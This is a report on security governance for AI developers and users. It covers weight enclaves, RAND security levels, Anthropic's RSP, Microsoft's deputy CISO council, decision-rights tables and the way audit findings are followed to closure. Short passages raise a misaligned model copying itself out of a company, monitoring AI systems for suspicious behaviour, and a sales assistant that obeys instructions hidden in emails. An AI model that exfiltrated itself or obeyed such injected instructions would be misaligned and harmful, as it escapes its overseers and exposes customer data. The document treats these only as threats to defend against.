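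Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site. Researchers can't open an interactive session there to explore a model's internals. The developer must test and cryptographically sign all code before it enters the enclave, and two people must approve any operation on the weights.

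The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, even for an intruder who had defeated every other safeguard. That would give the defenders a fair chance of noticing.

The rules for people and buildings are just as strict, and a sales department would probably struggle to work under them. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, and only those in the highest may enter the protected areas without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. These areas have shielding against electronic eavesdropping, no wireless devices and generally no windows.

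Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they ask whether any long-distance connection between sites could withstand an attack by a determined state. They also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, but leave specific measures against this to a later version.

RAND itself produced the second extension, which covers the know-how behind the models. A rival who learned a better training method would not need to steal the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) identifies 44 ways to attack such insights and proposes five security levels for them. A developer can gather its weights in one place, but insights are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a person can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. RAND presents the new levels as a way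 to assess protection and does not prescribe a single level for every developer.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Developers also set their own rules for protecting weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's SL4 appears only in the recommendations for the whole industry.

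Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4 for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For the first kind, Anthropic's own plan is to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections, which include limits on users and security controls. For the second, it plans to fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

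Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its security and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has therefore made some further commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy was firmer before February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

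A developer that believes SL4 is the right standard has thus declined to promise it unilaterally. This suggests that very strict security is expensive enough to weaken a company against its rivals, and supports the claim that the rest of the business couldn't operate under it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level, which would go further than any single company can.

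However, Anthropic's plan for its logs doesn't look much like a separate programme. It depends on seeing all critical AI development at once. An investigator who noticed an employee behaving oddly would probably also want that person's email and building-access records, which would normally belong to the general security programme.

### The July 2026 agenda

Gekker and colleagues, from seven organisations including RAND and the AI security company Irregular, wrote the best-known recent statement that AI needs a new approach to security. In their July 2026 agenda, they write that frontier AI brings threats that "legacy cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully address".

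The proposed priorities for the field came from interviews with senior experts, followed by a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the options. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be. One ranking orders the priorities by importance, using the average score. Another orders them by cost-effectiveness, which also takes into account the effort required and how much others were already doing. Individual specialists then wrote the detailed proposals, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. The ten priorities ranked most important include limits on what AI agents may do, hardware that protects a model while it is running, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights.

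The experts scored priorities, so the sentence about legacy practices is the paper's own framing, not a workshop finding. The word "alone" also makes it a modest claim. The paper calls for the field to build on existing security frameworks "rather than starting from scratch", and to develop new capabilities only where AI's risks demand them. Neither of its two top-ten lists recommends that companies set up a separate security programme for AI.

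Some of the authors have a financial interest in the subject. Irregular sells security testing and auditing to AI developers, and its staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclose all this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations. The conflict matters most where the agenda calls for more of what these companies sell, and less for the general claim, because NIST, which has nothing to sell, also considers AI's weaknesses harder to find and diagnose than those of other software in its draft Cyber AI Profile.

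### A separate programme or a stricter tier

There is strong evidence that some AI needs special controls, but an organisation can put them in a stricter tier of its existing programme instead of creating a separate one. The draft SL5 standard, for example, is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, and it states that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary. NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI likewise builds on existing controls.

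Even the strictest enclave depends on the rest of the company. Thiergart and colleagues want the programme against insider threats to coordinate information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources. A separate AI programme would have to borrow most of these people or hire its own. RAND's work on algorithmic insights raises a further problem, because a researcher who works in the enclave can still describe a new training method over dinner or type it into a shared document on the ordinary company network. A programme limited to the enclave could not control either.

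Duplication costs much less if the separate programme covers only the AI systems with weights worth stealing than if it covers every AI system. Suppose a company uses 300 AI systems, of which three contain such weights. A separate programme for all 300 would need a second inventory, a second risk register and a second round of audits, mostly for ordinary business software with a model inside. The company would also have to settle, for each system, which responsibilities belong to the AI programme and which to the general one. The three valuable models sit in an enclave with no outside connections, so they can't rely on the company's usual cloud services and would need much of their own equipment and staff under either arrangement. The savings from shared controls, which favour a single programme elsewhere, therefore largely disappear for these three.

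A tier can still lose the focus that a separate programme is supposed to provide. If the CISO can move its specialists to the payroll system at busy times, or the head of research can waive the two-person rule before a deadline, the tier has little practical effect. A budget that others can't spend and a named person who can refuse access would prevent this. The SL5 draft provides for such a person by making the chief security officer or a site security manager responsible for accrediting protected facilities. An organisation could adopt both measures without a second programme, and most organisations probably should.

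A separate programme makes more sense where the general one is too weak to build on, or where the AI division already works almost as an independent company with its own buildings and networks. The distinction matters less at a company whose main business is developing models, because protecting weights is already a large part of its CISO's job. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's CISO and a deputy CISO at Anthropic for contributing to the draft. This is weak evidence about how either company organises its security, but it suggests that their general security leaders are closely involved in protecting the weights.

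## The case for local ownership under central rules

A stricter tier for a few valuable models does not settle who should make decisions about the other systems. Supporters of local ownership think the team that builds or runs a system should usually make them, whether it writes its own rules (full delegation) or works within common ones (a hybrid). Microsoft runs a very large hybrid and has published a good deal about how it works.

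### The argument for full delegation

The team that built an AI agent knows why the agent can read a particular database and what would stop working if it couldn't. A central security department can ask the team, but it may not know which questions matter. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer and deputy CISO of Microsoft Azure, says in SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that nobody could be an expert in everything Microsoft does, and that some decisions about risk require deep expertise and time for long discussions with engineering leaders.

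A local team can also act quickly. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI sales assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming emails. If her team has authority over the assistant, she can cut off its access to customer records within minutes and design a proper fix later. Otherwise she may have to explain the problem to people who have never seen the assistant, then wait for their approval. An AI team may also rewrite a system's instructions or switch to a newer model several times a month, so a central department that had to approve every change would soon have a long queue.

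Supporters also argue that local teams have better incentives. A central security department takes the blame for a breach but gets little credit when a product launches on time, so it has a reason to be too strict. A product team loses sales if its rules are too strict and customers if they are too lax, which should encourage it to balance the two risks.

The argument about incentives is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that the harm from a bad decision stays with the team that made it, which isn't true of a poisoned dataset. A team's knowledge of its own system also doesn't extend to everything connected to it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of the company's security work, says that the most serious failures rarely come from a single missing control. Microsoft has built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, accounts, network and live operation together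 to find combinations of weaknesses that a review of one layer would miss. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings.

Full delegation therefore suits units that share very little, such as a hotel chain and a watchmaker that belong to the same group but have separate networks and suppliers. It suits product teams much less if they share a login service and train models on the same machines.

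### What stays at the centre

Supporters of a hybrid accept that local teams know their systems best, but they want the centre to set minimum requirements and provide tools that make those requirements easy to meet. Microsoft does this through its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security effort launched in November 2023. The company produces too much software for a central office to inspect all of it. According to its *September 2024 progress report* (2024), it had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, who produced five million software builds a month.

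Microsoft instead offers its teams "paved paths", which are recommended tools and practices. When it makes one compulsory, it calls the requirement a standard. Each standard must be specific enough to apply to particular code or infrastructure, and must include a plan for keeping systems compliant. Templates help new projects comply from the start, automated checks keep them compliant, and a central inventory shows which older systems still need work and who owns them. By September 2024, 85% of the production build pipelines for Microsoft's commercial cloud used centrally governed templates. The templates govern the automated process that turns code into a running product, so a team using one can still decide what its product does.

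Microsoft combines rules with tools because it found that developers tend to work around security requirements that slow them down. It therefore wants every standard to make their work easier as well as safer, which partly concedes the point about speed. If a central rule comes with a poor tool, many developers may quietly break the rule, and that is harder to detect than an open difference in local rules.

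### The 2023 intrusion

Microsoft reorganised its security leadership after a serious failure. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft, which had not detected it.

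The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The board found that the hackers had a signing key, a secret Microsoft used to create the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. This let them forge tokens. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key.

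Microsoft had two login systems, one for consumers and a newer one for organisations. The newer system replaced its signing keys automatically. Staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for the responsible teams about old keys, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

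An old consumer key should have endangered only consumer accounts. But customers had asked for a single service that listed the valid keys for both the consumer and organisational systems, and Microsoft had not properly updated the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart. Some applications for organisations, including email, therefore accepted a consumer key. Someone who looked only at the consumer system would have greatly underestimated the danger of leaving the key in use.

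The review board concluded that Microsoft's mistakes together pointed to a failure of its "organizational controls and governance" and of its security culture. It mainly criticised the company for giving too little priority to security investment and risk management, not for having too many people in charge. It wanted the chief executive and the board of directors to oversee reforms directly and hold leaders at every level accountable, which a company could do under any of the three arrangements.

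### Thirteen deputies and a council

In May 2024, Microsoft published a response to the review that included a governance body of deputy CISOs (Microsoft, 2024). That September it announced the Cybersecurity Governance Council, made up of CISO Igor Tsyganskiy and 13 deputies. Cybersecurity Dive reported the council as part of a larger restructuring after the review board's criticism.

Some deputies cover businesses that build products, such as Azure, Microsoft 365 and gaming. Others cover subjects that affect many products, such as identity, government customers and threats to the company. One covers core systems together with mergers and acquisitions. The review had also criticised Microsoft's handling of an acquisition, because the company gave network access to an engineer from a newly acquired business without noticing that the same hackers had already compromised the engineer's device.

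Microsoft has a deputy for AI, which gives it a named specialist in AI security without a separate programme. The AI deputy sits on the same council as the deputies for identity and Azure, whose systems an AI product is likely to depend on.

The structure has continued to change. According to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025), the company added deputies for three more functions:

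- supply chain and third parties
- business functions, marketing and finance
- compliance with EU cybersecurity legislation

Microsoft later promoted two executives to a new rank of operating CISO, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. One is responsible for core infrastructure, corporate applications and the security of acquisitions, and the other for operations and compliance. Both report directly to Tsyganskiy, as do the teams that gather intelligence on attackers and test the company's defences, so the centre of this hybrid has a substantial staff.

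### Who reports to whom

According to Microsoft's September 2024 report, each deputy for an engineering division belonged to that division, while the deputies for security functions reported to the CISO. SecurityWeek later wrote that every deputy reports to the CISO and, where relevant, also to the head of a product or service. Russinovich, for example, reported to the executive vice president in charge of the cloud and AI division.

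The double reporting line is meant to give each product's leader expert advice and the CISO a picture of the whole company. But a deputy who wants to delay a product launch may have to say so to the person responsible for it, who may also influence the deputy's pay and promotion.

The CISO has a similar problem. According to Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, he reports to the executive vice president of Cloud + AI, who also runs a division whose products the CISO has to protect. Microsoft has an executive vice president for security, Hayete Gallot, who reports to the chief executive (*Updates in two of our core priorities*, February 2026), but the CISO does not report to her.

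Microsoft has some safeguards against this conflict of interest. Its directors review cybersecurity at least quarterly, and the CISO is among the executives who brief them, so he does not depend entirely on his own manager to pass on bad news. Microsoft also has a process for escalating significant issues to senior management and the directors.

### Who decides on a shared risk

According to the annual report, the council is responsible for "determining the appropriate cybersecurity risk level and mitigations" for the company. It also approves the results of the company-wide security risk assessment. Each division's deputy manages that division's risks, but the deputies decide together how much risk the company should tolerate and how to mitigate it.

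If a fault in the common login service let an AI assistant in Microsoft 365 open files that its user should not see, the identity team would have to fix it, but Microsoft 365 customers would suffer the harm. The deputies for identity, Microsoft 365 and AI, who all sit on the council, would each have an interest in the case. In its July 2026 summary, Microsoft also mentions a centralised risk register, which should stop the three from keeping conflicting records of the same problem.

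Microsoft explains who would hear about a serious issue, but not who would settle a dispute over how quickly to fix it. If the head of identity engineering wanted six months for the repair and the head of Microsoft 365 wanted it done in two weeks, the decision would presumably go to an executive with authority over both divisions, in some cases the chief executive.

According to the governance summary in Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the arrangement aims to strengthen accountability, reduce silos and base decisions on "both technical reality and business impact". These aims are sensible, but an organisation copying Microsoft would still have to write its own rule for breaking a tie.

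### Microsoft's progress figures

Microsoft has made considerable progress on the particular weaknesses behind the 2023 intrusion. By September 2024 it had automated the replacement of signing keys in the login systems for its public and US government clouds, and moved the keys into specialised hardware that makes them harder to steal. One standard piece of software was checking more than 73% of the login tokens for Microsoft's own applications. By April 2025, about 90% of tokens were checked in a standard way, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

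The figures for July 2026 cover much more of the company:

- Login methods that resist phishing protected 99.97% of combinations of user and device.
- Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications, up from 730,000 in September 2024.
- It had withdrawn public access from more than 732,000 resources.
- It had fixed more than 550,000 critical and high-risk vulnerabilities in open-source software.
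- Its default settings stopped 83% of build pipelines from downloading software packages from unapproved sources.

Progress towards the initiative's formal objectives looks slower. In November 2025, five of the 28 objectives were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. By July 2026, three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the number that had not yet made significant progress fell only from 11 to ten in eight months.

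These figures do not isolate the effect of the deputies or the council. Microsoft also devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work, tied senior executives' pay to security, made security part of every employee's performance review and had its top leaders check progress every week. Any of these could have produced much of the improvement under a fully centralised programme. The common software for checking tokens is a central standard, which Microsoft could have imposed without appointing deputies.

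Most of the figures also count safeguards rather than prevented attacks. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* says that the company verifies its numbers internally before publication, and that stopping old risks from returning is harder than removing them once. A count of deleted applications does not show how many new ones have replaced them.

Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, explains the improvement differently. He argues that Microsoft put security first only when the US government pressed it to, and that the pressure eased after the Trump administration disbanded the review board. He sees the replacement of Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, in February 2026 as a sign of retreat. Microsoft's chief executive said that he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to return to hands-on engineering. The July figures are slight evidence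 against Uren's prediction, but five months is a short time to test it. If he is right about the cause, another company that copied Microsoft's organisational structure might see little benefit.

### AI governance in a company of 50 units

Microsoft has strong central leadership, but many companies have much less control over their divisions. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, October 2025) examined a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Each unit had its own data infrastructure and could decide which AI systems to build and use. Four of the paper's nine authors were at Stanford University and the other five at the luxury goods group LVMH.

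The study is about responsible AI, which includes fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability and accountability. Although security is not its subject, it examines the closely related question of how central rules work when units have most of the power.

The researchers planned the assessment to run from June 2024 to May 2025. They worked through groups of AI systems that the company had built itself, such as those that recommend products, forecast sales or choose an audience for advertising. The company selected the systems, prioritising those that were high-risk or frequently used. At first the researchers sent questions and then held interviews. Later they asked for written answers in advance and used interviews to follow up, which allowed more people to take part. They compared the answers with internal documents but had no direct access to the systems' code or data.

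The company had a charter of AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but it was still developing a way to check compliance. The researchers found that adoption of such central guidance varied widely and depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone enthusiastic about responsible AI. Some teams measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others measured only its performance.

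Responsibility for risk was also fragmented. The researchers write that there is "often no single escalation path for high-risk projects". A unit might deal with an incident by itself and never tell the others, which could then make the same mistake. Practice appeared more consistent where the company had explicitly assigned responsibilities, such as documentation or monitoring.

The study also weakens the claim that independent units bear the consequences of their own choices. More than half of the AI systems in use across the units had been partly developed at group level. A fault in one of those systems could affect many units at once, even if the units were formally independent.

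Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend a hybrid with three layers. The group sets minimum standards and defines roles, a central team provides tools and advice, and the units apply them and monitor their own systems. They also advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that the group knows where its units use AI and who evaluates it.

This is useful evidence of how responsibility can get lost, but it comes from one company. The paper does not report how many projects lacked an escalation path or test its recommended arrangement against another. Visibility is unlikely to be enough for security unless the central team can also stop a dangerous system.

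### Written decision rights

The main objection to any hybrid is that when the product team, the infrastructure team and the CISO are all responsible for a system, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem, and nobody takes responsibility for it. Microsoft's published descriptions show how easily responsibilities overlap. According to its September 2024 report, the council's members are collectively responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. According to the web page for Microsoft's *Office of the CISO*, that office is accountable for managing the same risk. People inside the company may know exactly what each is supposed to do, but the published wording would not settle a dispute about it.

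Supporters of hybrids reply that an organisation can write down who makes each decision. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) quotes a recommendation that an AI governance committee should define "decision rights and escalation paths with clear accountability", especially for higher-risk uses. A decision right gives a named post the authority to make a particular choice, which is more specific than a general responsibility for security.

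In the invented example below, an insurance company's claims division has built an AI assistant that reads claims and pays small ones automatically. The assistant uses the company's common login service and a training cluster shared with other divisions.

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they must consult | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the assistant's wording | Product lead | Nobody | The old wording stays |
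| Raise the limit on automatic payments | Head of claims | Deputy CISO for claims, fraud team | The old limit stays |
| Admit a new dataset to the shared cluster | Head of AI infrastructure | Data team, other users of the cluster | The dataset stays out |
| Leave a serious gap open when it affects only claims | Head of claims | Deputy CISO for claims | The CISO decides after five days |
| Leave a serious gap open when it affects other divisions | CISO | Every affected division | The chief executive decides after five days |
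| Switch the assistant off in an emergency | Duty engineer in claims or security | Nobody | Either engineer can act alone |
| Switch it back on | CISO | Head of claims | The assistant stays off |

Suppose a tester discovers that the assistant's account can read payroll records. This gap affects the human resources division, so the head of claims has no authority to leave it open, even if it seems unimportant because the assistant has no reason to read those records. The CISO must consult human resources, then either order a repair or sign a risk acceptance. Without the table, the claims team might wait for the infrastructure team to correct the account, while the infrastructure team assumes that claims asked for the access.

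Each decision in the table belongs to one post, except the emergency shutdown, which either of two people can order independently because a delay would probably be worse than an unnecessary interruption. The last column is there to prevent a team from getting its way by not answering emails. Where a delay could be dangerous, the decision goes to someone more senior or the system stays in its safer state.

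The hardest part is deciding which row of the table applies. The head of claims has an incentive to describe every gap as local, so someone outside the division should decide. The deputy CISO for claims could do it if the CISO rather than the head of claims controlled the deputy's pay and promotion. New kinds of decision will also arise, such as whether the assistant may give instructions to another division's agent. The company could send any decision missing from the table to the CISO until it adds a row for it.

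A table has little effect if powerful managers can ignore it. Uren recalls a 2022 press profile which reported that long-serving Microsoft managers resisted Bell's suggestions for responding faster to vulnerabilities. Bell had a senior title and a large organisation, but he evidently could not give those managers orders. The chief executive therefore has to back the CISO in disagreements with a profitable division, at least on the few decisions that the table reserves for the centre. If it reserves too many, the engineer with the faulty sales assistant will again have to wait for permission.

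## How auditors follow a control gap until it is closed

A table of decision rights names the person who must deal with a gap, but it doesn't show whether that person did anything or whether the repair worked. In most large organisations, internal auditors check this on behalf of the board. They record the gap as a finding and follow it until a test confirms that the repair worked. For some findings, a manager instead decides to accept the risk, or the decision has to go to someone more senior.

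A hypothetical company trains AI models and keeps all their weights in one storage system. Its customer application loads released models through a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. The account needs to read only those models, but it can also read all the unreleased ones.

### Evidence and severity

An auditor compares a criterion with a condition under the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), issued by the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional association. The criterion here is the company's rule that only the training machines and six named engineers may read unreleased weights. The condition is what the service account can actually do. If the two differ, the auditor has a potential finding.

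The auditor establishes the condition by putting a harmless file next to the unreleased weights and opening it with the service account. A screenshot of the account's settings would be weaker evidence, because a setting elsewhere might override them. The IIA requires records good enough for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same result, so the auditor writes down the account, the file, the date and what happened.

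The auditor and the managers concerned also look for the root cause. In this case, the infrastructure team gave the account access to the whole store because the model team kept released and unreleased weights in the same folder. If the company corrects only the permission, the next program that needs a model will probably get the same broad access. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to find the cause of a failure and check whether similar failures exist elsewhere. For example, a dozen other accounts might have the same permission.

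Severity depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given the controls that already work. A thief would first have to break into the customer application, but that application is open to the internet and the unreleased weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns, so the auditor rates the finding as high. The IIA leaves the rating scale to each organisation's head of internal audit, so a "high" finding at one company may be a "medium" at another. Different scales within one company are a bigger problem, because they can give the same gap two deadlines.

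### Owner, plan and deadline

The auditor's final report must name the people responsible for dealing with each finding and give the planned completion date. Managers fix the gap, since an auditor who did so would later be testing their own work. If auditors and managers disagree about what to do, the IIA requires them to follow a set procedure in which both can explain their reasons and reach a resolution.

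The remediation plan then breaks the repair into steps, which matters most when several teams are involved. If the plan's only entry is "correct the account's permission by 1 May", no one can tell from it in March that the first of three teams is already late and the other two can't start.

NIST's SP 800-53 covers remediation plans in two controls. CA-5 requires a plan for each system, which the organisation must update using the results of assessments, audits and monitoring. PM-4 requires an organisation-wide process to ensure that these plans exist, are maintained and reported, and fit the organisation's priorities. Three teams could each satisfy CA-5 with their own plan, but PM-4 would still require someone to look at all three plans together.

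### Compensating controls

The company can't close this gap in a day, because removing the permission before the repair is ready would stop the application from loading any models. In the meantime, the company can lower the risk with compensating controls. For example, the infrastructure team could set an alert for any attempt by the account to read an unreleased model, and limit how much data the account can download in an hour.

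The auditor should test the compensating control as well, since an alert that nobody receives is useless. The control also needs an end date. Otherwise the team may start treating the alert as the repair, particularly if someone has lowered the finding's severity because of it. A register can avoid this by recording two ratings, one for the original gap and one for the risk while the compensating control is working.

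### Retest and closure

Standard 15.2 requires internal auditors to confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions. Auditors must ask about progress, do follow-up assessments according to risk, and keep the status up to date in a tracking system. Asking about progress gives auditors only the account of the person responsible for the action. The follow-up assessment provides the evidence, but the standard lets auditors choose which completed actions to assess. A company can therefore follow Standard 15.2 and still close some minor findings without a test.

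For a serious finding, the auditor should at least repeat the original test. With the service account, that means trying to open the same file again. The auditor might also try to reach the weights through another account, because a team under pressure may have moved the access instead of removing it.

Some repairs take longer to test. If the company promises a monthly review of who can read its weights, an auditor can't confirm on the first day that the reviews will happen. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountancy body ACCA, recommends agreeing in advance how to report actions that are complete but need testing over a period, how to treat partial repairs, and who in internal audit may clear an action. Without such an agreement, a manager who has corrected nine accounts out of ten may argue that the finding is closed.

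IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2025) recommends monitoring every audit action until it is formally closed. A good closure record includes the test date, the tester's name and the result, so that a later auditor can see why the organisation considered the gap closed.

### Closure rates and ageing

Suppose a company has 40 findings and the owners have marked 28 as closed. It reports a closure rate of 28/40, or 70%. Auditors then retest all 28, and seven of them, or a quarter, fail. Only 21 gaps are closed, so the true rate is 21/40, or 52.5%.

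If the company records those seven failures as new findings and leaves the old entries closed, it will have 47 findings and 28 closures, an inflated closure rate of about 60%. The seven gaps will also look new, even if some are a year old. Reopening each original entry with its original date avoids both errors.

A company can also raise the rate by leaving out the risks it has accepted. If managers accept five of the 12 findings that nobody has claimed to close, and the company drops those five from the total, the rate rises from 52.5% (21/40) to 60% (21/35) without any repairs. The company should report accepted risks separately.

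The closure rate also treats every finding as equal. A team that repairs 21 minor gaps but leaves open an account that can read unreleased weights has the same rate as a team that fixes the account and 20 minor gaps. The board therefore needs figures by severity and the age of the findings still open. The average time to close a finding is a poor substitute for age because it excludes the gaps that nobody has repaired. If the 21 closures took 30 days on average and the other 19 findings have been open for 200 days, reporting only the 30-day average would be very misleading.

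Extensions can distort the count of overdue findings. If an owner moves a finding's deadline from May to August, the finding no longer counts as overdue in June. The register should keep the original deadline next to the current one, and someone other than the owner should approve any extension.

In Standard 12.2, the IIA suggests measuring the percentage of action plans that managers have completed and that "result in desired outcomes". This measure is closer to 52.5% than to 70%, because it excludes failed repairs. The IIA adds that the percentage doesn't measure only the auditors' performance, since managers are responsible for the repairs.

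### Risk acceptance

Sometimes a repair isn't worth making. If the company plans to retire its customer application in six weeks and the repair would take eight, it may be sensible to keep the alert running and wait. A manager can then sign a risk acceptance. This differs from closure because the gap remains, and from a compensating control on its own because the company no longer intends to make the repair.

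Under the standards, managers, not auditors, decide whether to accept a risk. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the risk owner, the person accountable for managing a risk, to accept any risk that remains after treatment. In US federal agencies, the authorising official does this. It is less clear who should decide for the service account, because the head of the platform team may own the application, but the model team would lose most from a theft. As with the insurance company's claims assistant, the decision should go to someone with authority over both teams, probably the CISO or the chief executive.

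The chief audit executive cannot approve or reject a manager's decision to accept a risk, but must judge whether the risk exceeds what the organisation is willing to tolerate. The IIA suggests that auditors record the risk, the reason for concern, the manager's reason for not acting, the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date. It is also useful to record an expiry date, because the reason for accepting a risk may stop applying. For example, a manager may accept a risk because the application is due to close in six weeks, but the application may still be running a year later.

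Managers can also accept a risk without signing anything, by letting a deadline pass. When managers miss a completion date, Standard 15.2 requires the auditors to obtain an explanation, record it and discuss it with the chief audit executive, who then decides whether senior management has, "by delay or inaction", accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates.

### Escalation paths

Standard 11.5 sets out what happens next:

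1. The chief audit executive talks to the manager responsible for the risk and tries to agree on a new plan.
2. If they can't agree, the chief audit executive takes the matter to senior management.
3. If senior management doesn't resolve it, the matter goes to the board, which decides how to deal with the managers.

The chief audit executive has to raise the problem but isn't responsible for solving it. The IIA doesn't set a time limit for each step and expects the board to decide which issues should be escalated to it and how, so the company needs to write its own escalation rules. For example, the company might send a finding rated high to the CISO on the day it becomes overdue, to the chief executive after 14 days and to the board after 30. A gap that an attacker is already using should be reported directly to the people who can shut down the system.

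Escalation is also useful before anything is late. If the platform team refuses to change the application until the model team has reorganised its folders, and the model team is busy with a launch, the owner of the finding should be able to ask for a decision in the first week.

Audit follow-up works only if senior leaders act on it. Internal auditors at both Equifax and Capital One had raised security concerns before those companies suffered large data breaches.

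### Which standards set a deadline

Most audit and security standards require organisations to repair gaps promptly but let them set the deadline. The IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025), a mandatory supplement to the Standards, is typical. Whenever an audit covers cybersecurity, the auditors must assess whether the organisation has a process to "quickly escalate" any risk that reaches an unacceptable level. They must also assess whether managers periodically review control failures and whether those failures are reported and fixed promptly. The IIA issued the requirement in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. It doesn't mention AI, but its provisions on managing users' access cover the service account.

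ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the timing to the organisation too. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, and the organisation must choose auditors in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. After a failure, clause 10.2 requires the organisation to correct it, deal with the consequences, consider how to remove the cause and review whether the correction worked. That review amounts to a retest, though the standard doesn't specify who should carry it out.

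The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) turns some of this into law for banks, insurers and other financial firms. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Article 6, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires regular internal audits of how a firm manages its technology risks, except at the smallest firms. The auditors must be suitably independent and know enough about the technology. Firms must also have a formal follow-up process with "rules for the timely verification and remediation of critical ICT audit findings". A bank must therefore have rules for checking that critical problems have been fixed, as well as for fixing them, but DORA doesn't define "timely".

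The US Department of Defense sets a deadline for closing control gaps under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

| Standard or law | What it requires | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|
| IIA Standards 15.1, 15.2 and 11.5 | A named owner and planned date, confirmation of the repair, and escalation of excessive risk | The organisation decides |
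| IIA Cybersecurity Topical Requirement | An assessment of whether escalation is quick and remediation timely | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 27001, clauses 9.2 and 10.2 | Impartial audits, correction, and a review of whether the correction worked | The organisation decides |
| NIST SP 800-53, CA-5 and PM-4 | A remediation plan for each system and a process covering all the plans | The organisation decides, and also chooses how often to update the plans |
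| DORA, Article 6 | Independent audits and formal rules for following up critical findings | The firm decides, but must have rules |
| CMMC, levels 2 and 3 | A second assessment of the requirements the contractor failed | 180 days |

### How the 180-day limit works

The second of CMMC's three levels has 110 security requirements, each worth one, three or five points, and a contractor loses the points for each one it fails. The rule in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lets a contractor with some failures get a conditional status if it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the number of requirements. Each failure it leaves for later must be worth only one point, with a limited exception for encryption. It cannot postpone certain requirements, such as escorting visitors and having a system security plan.

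A contractor that fails ten one-point requirements scores 100 and may qualify, but one that fails a single five-point requirement does not qualify, despite scoring 105, because that gap is too serious to fix later. The distinction between how many gaps there are and which ones can wait is useful for other organisations too.

The contractor then has 180 days to close its remediation plan and confirm this in a second assessment, which covers only the requirements it failed. If it misses this deadline, the conditional status expires. The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) applies the same limit to Levels 2 and 3. Level 1, which covers less sensitive information, allows no remediation plans.

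The 180-day limit applies to failures that an assessment has recorded, not to every weakness a contractor knows about. If a control breaks after the contractor has put it in place, the assessor can still count the requirement as met, provided the contractor has an "operational plan of action" that shows progress towards a repair. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a guide from a company that works on CMMC compliance, explains that such a plan has no set timeline.

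The programme's future is also uncertain. In July 2026, the department suspended the next phase, which was due to start on 10 November. *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reported that this phase would have required many contractors to undergo independent assessments. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reported that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work.

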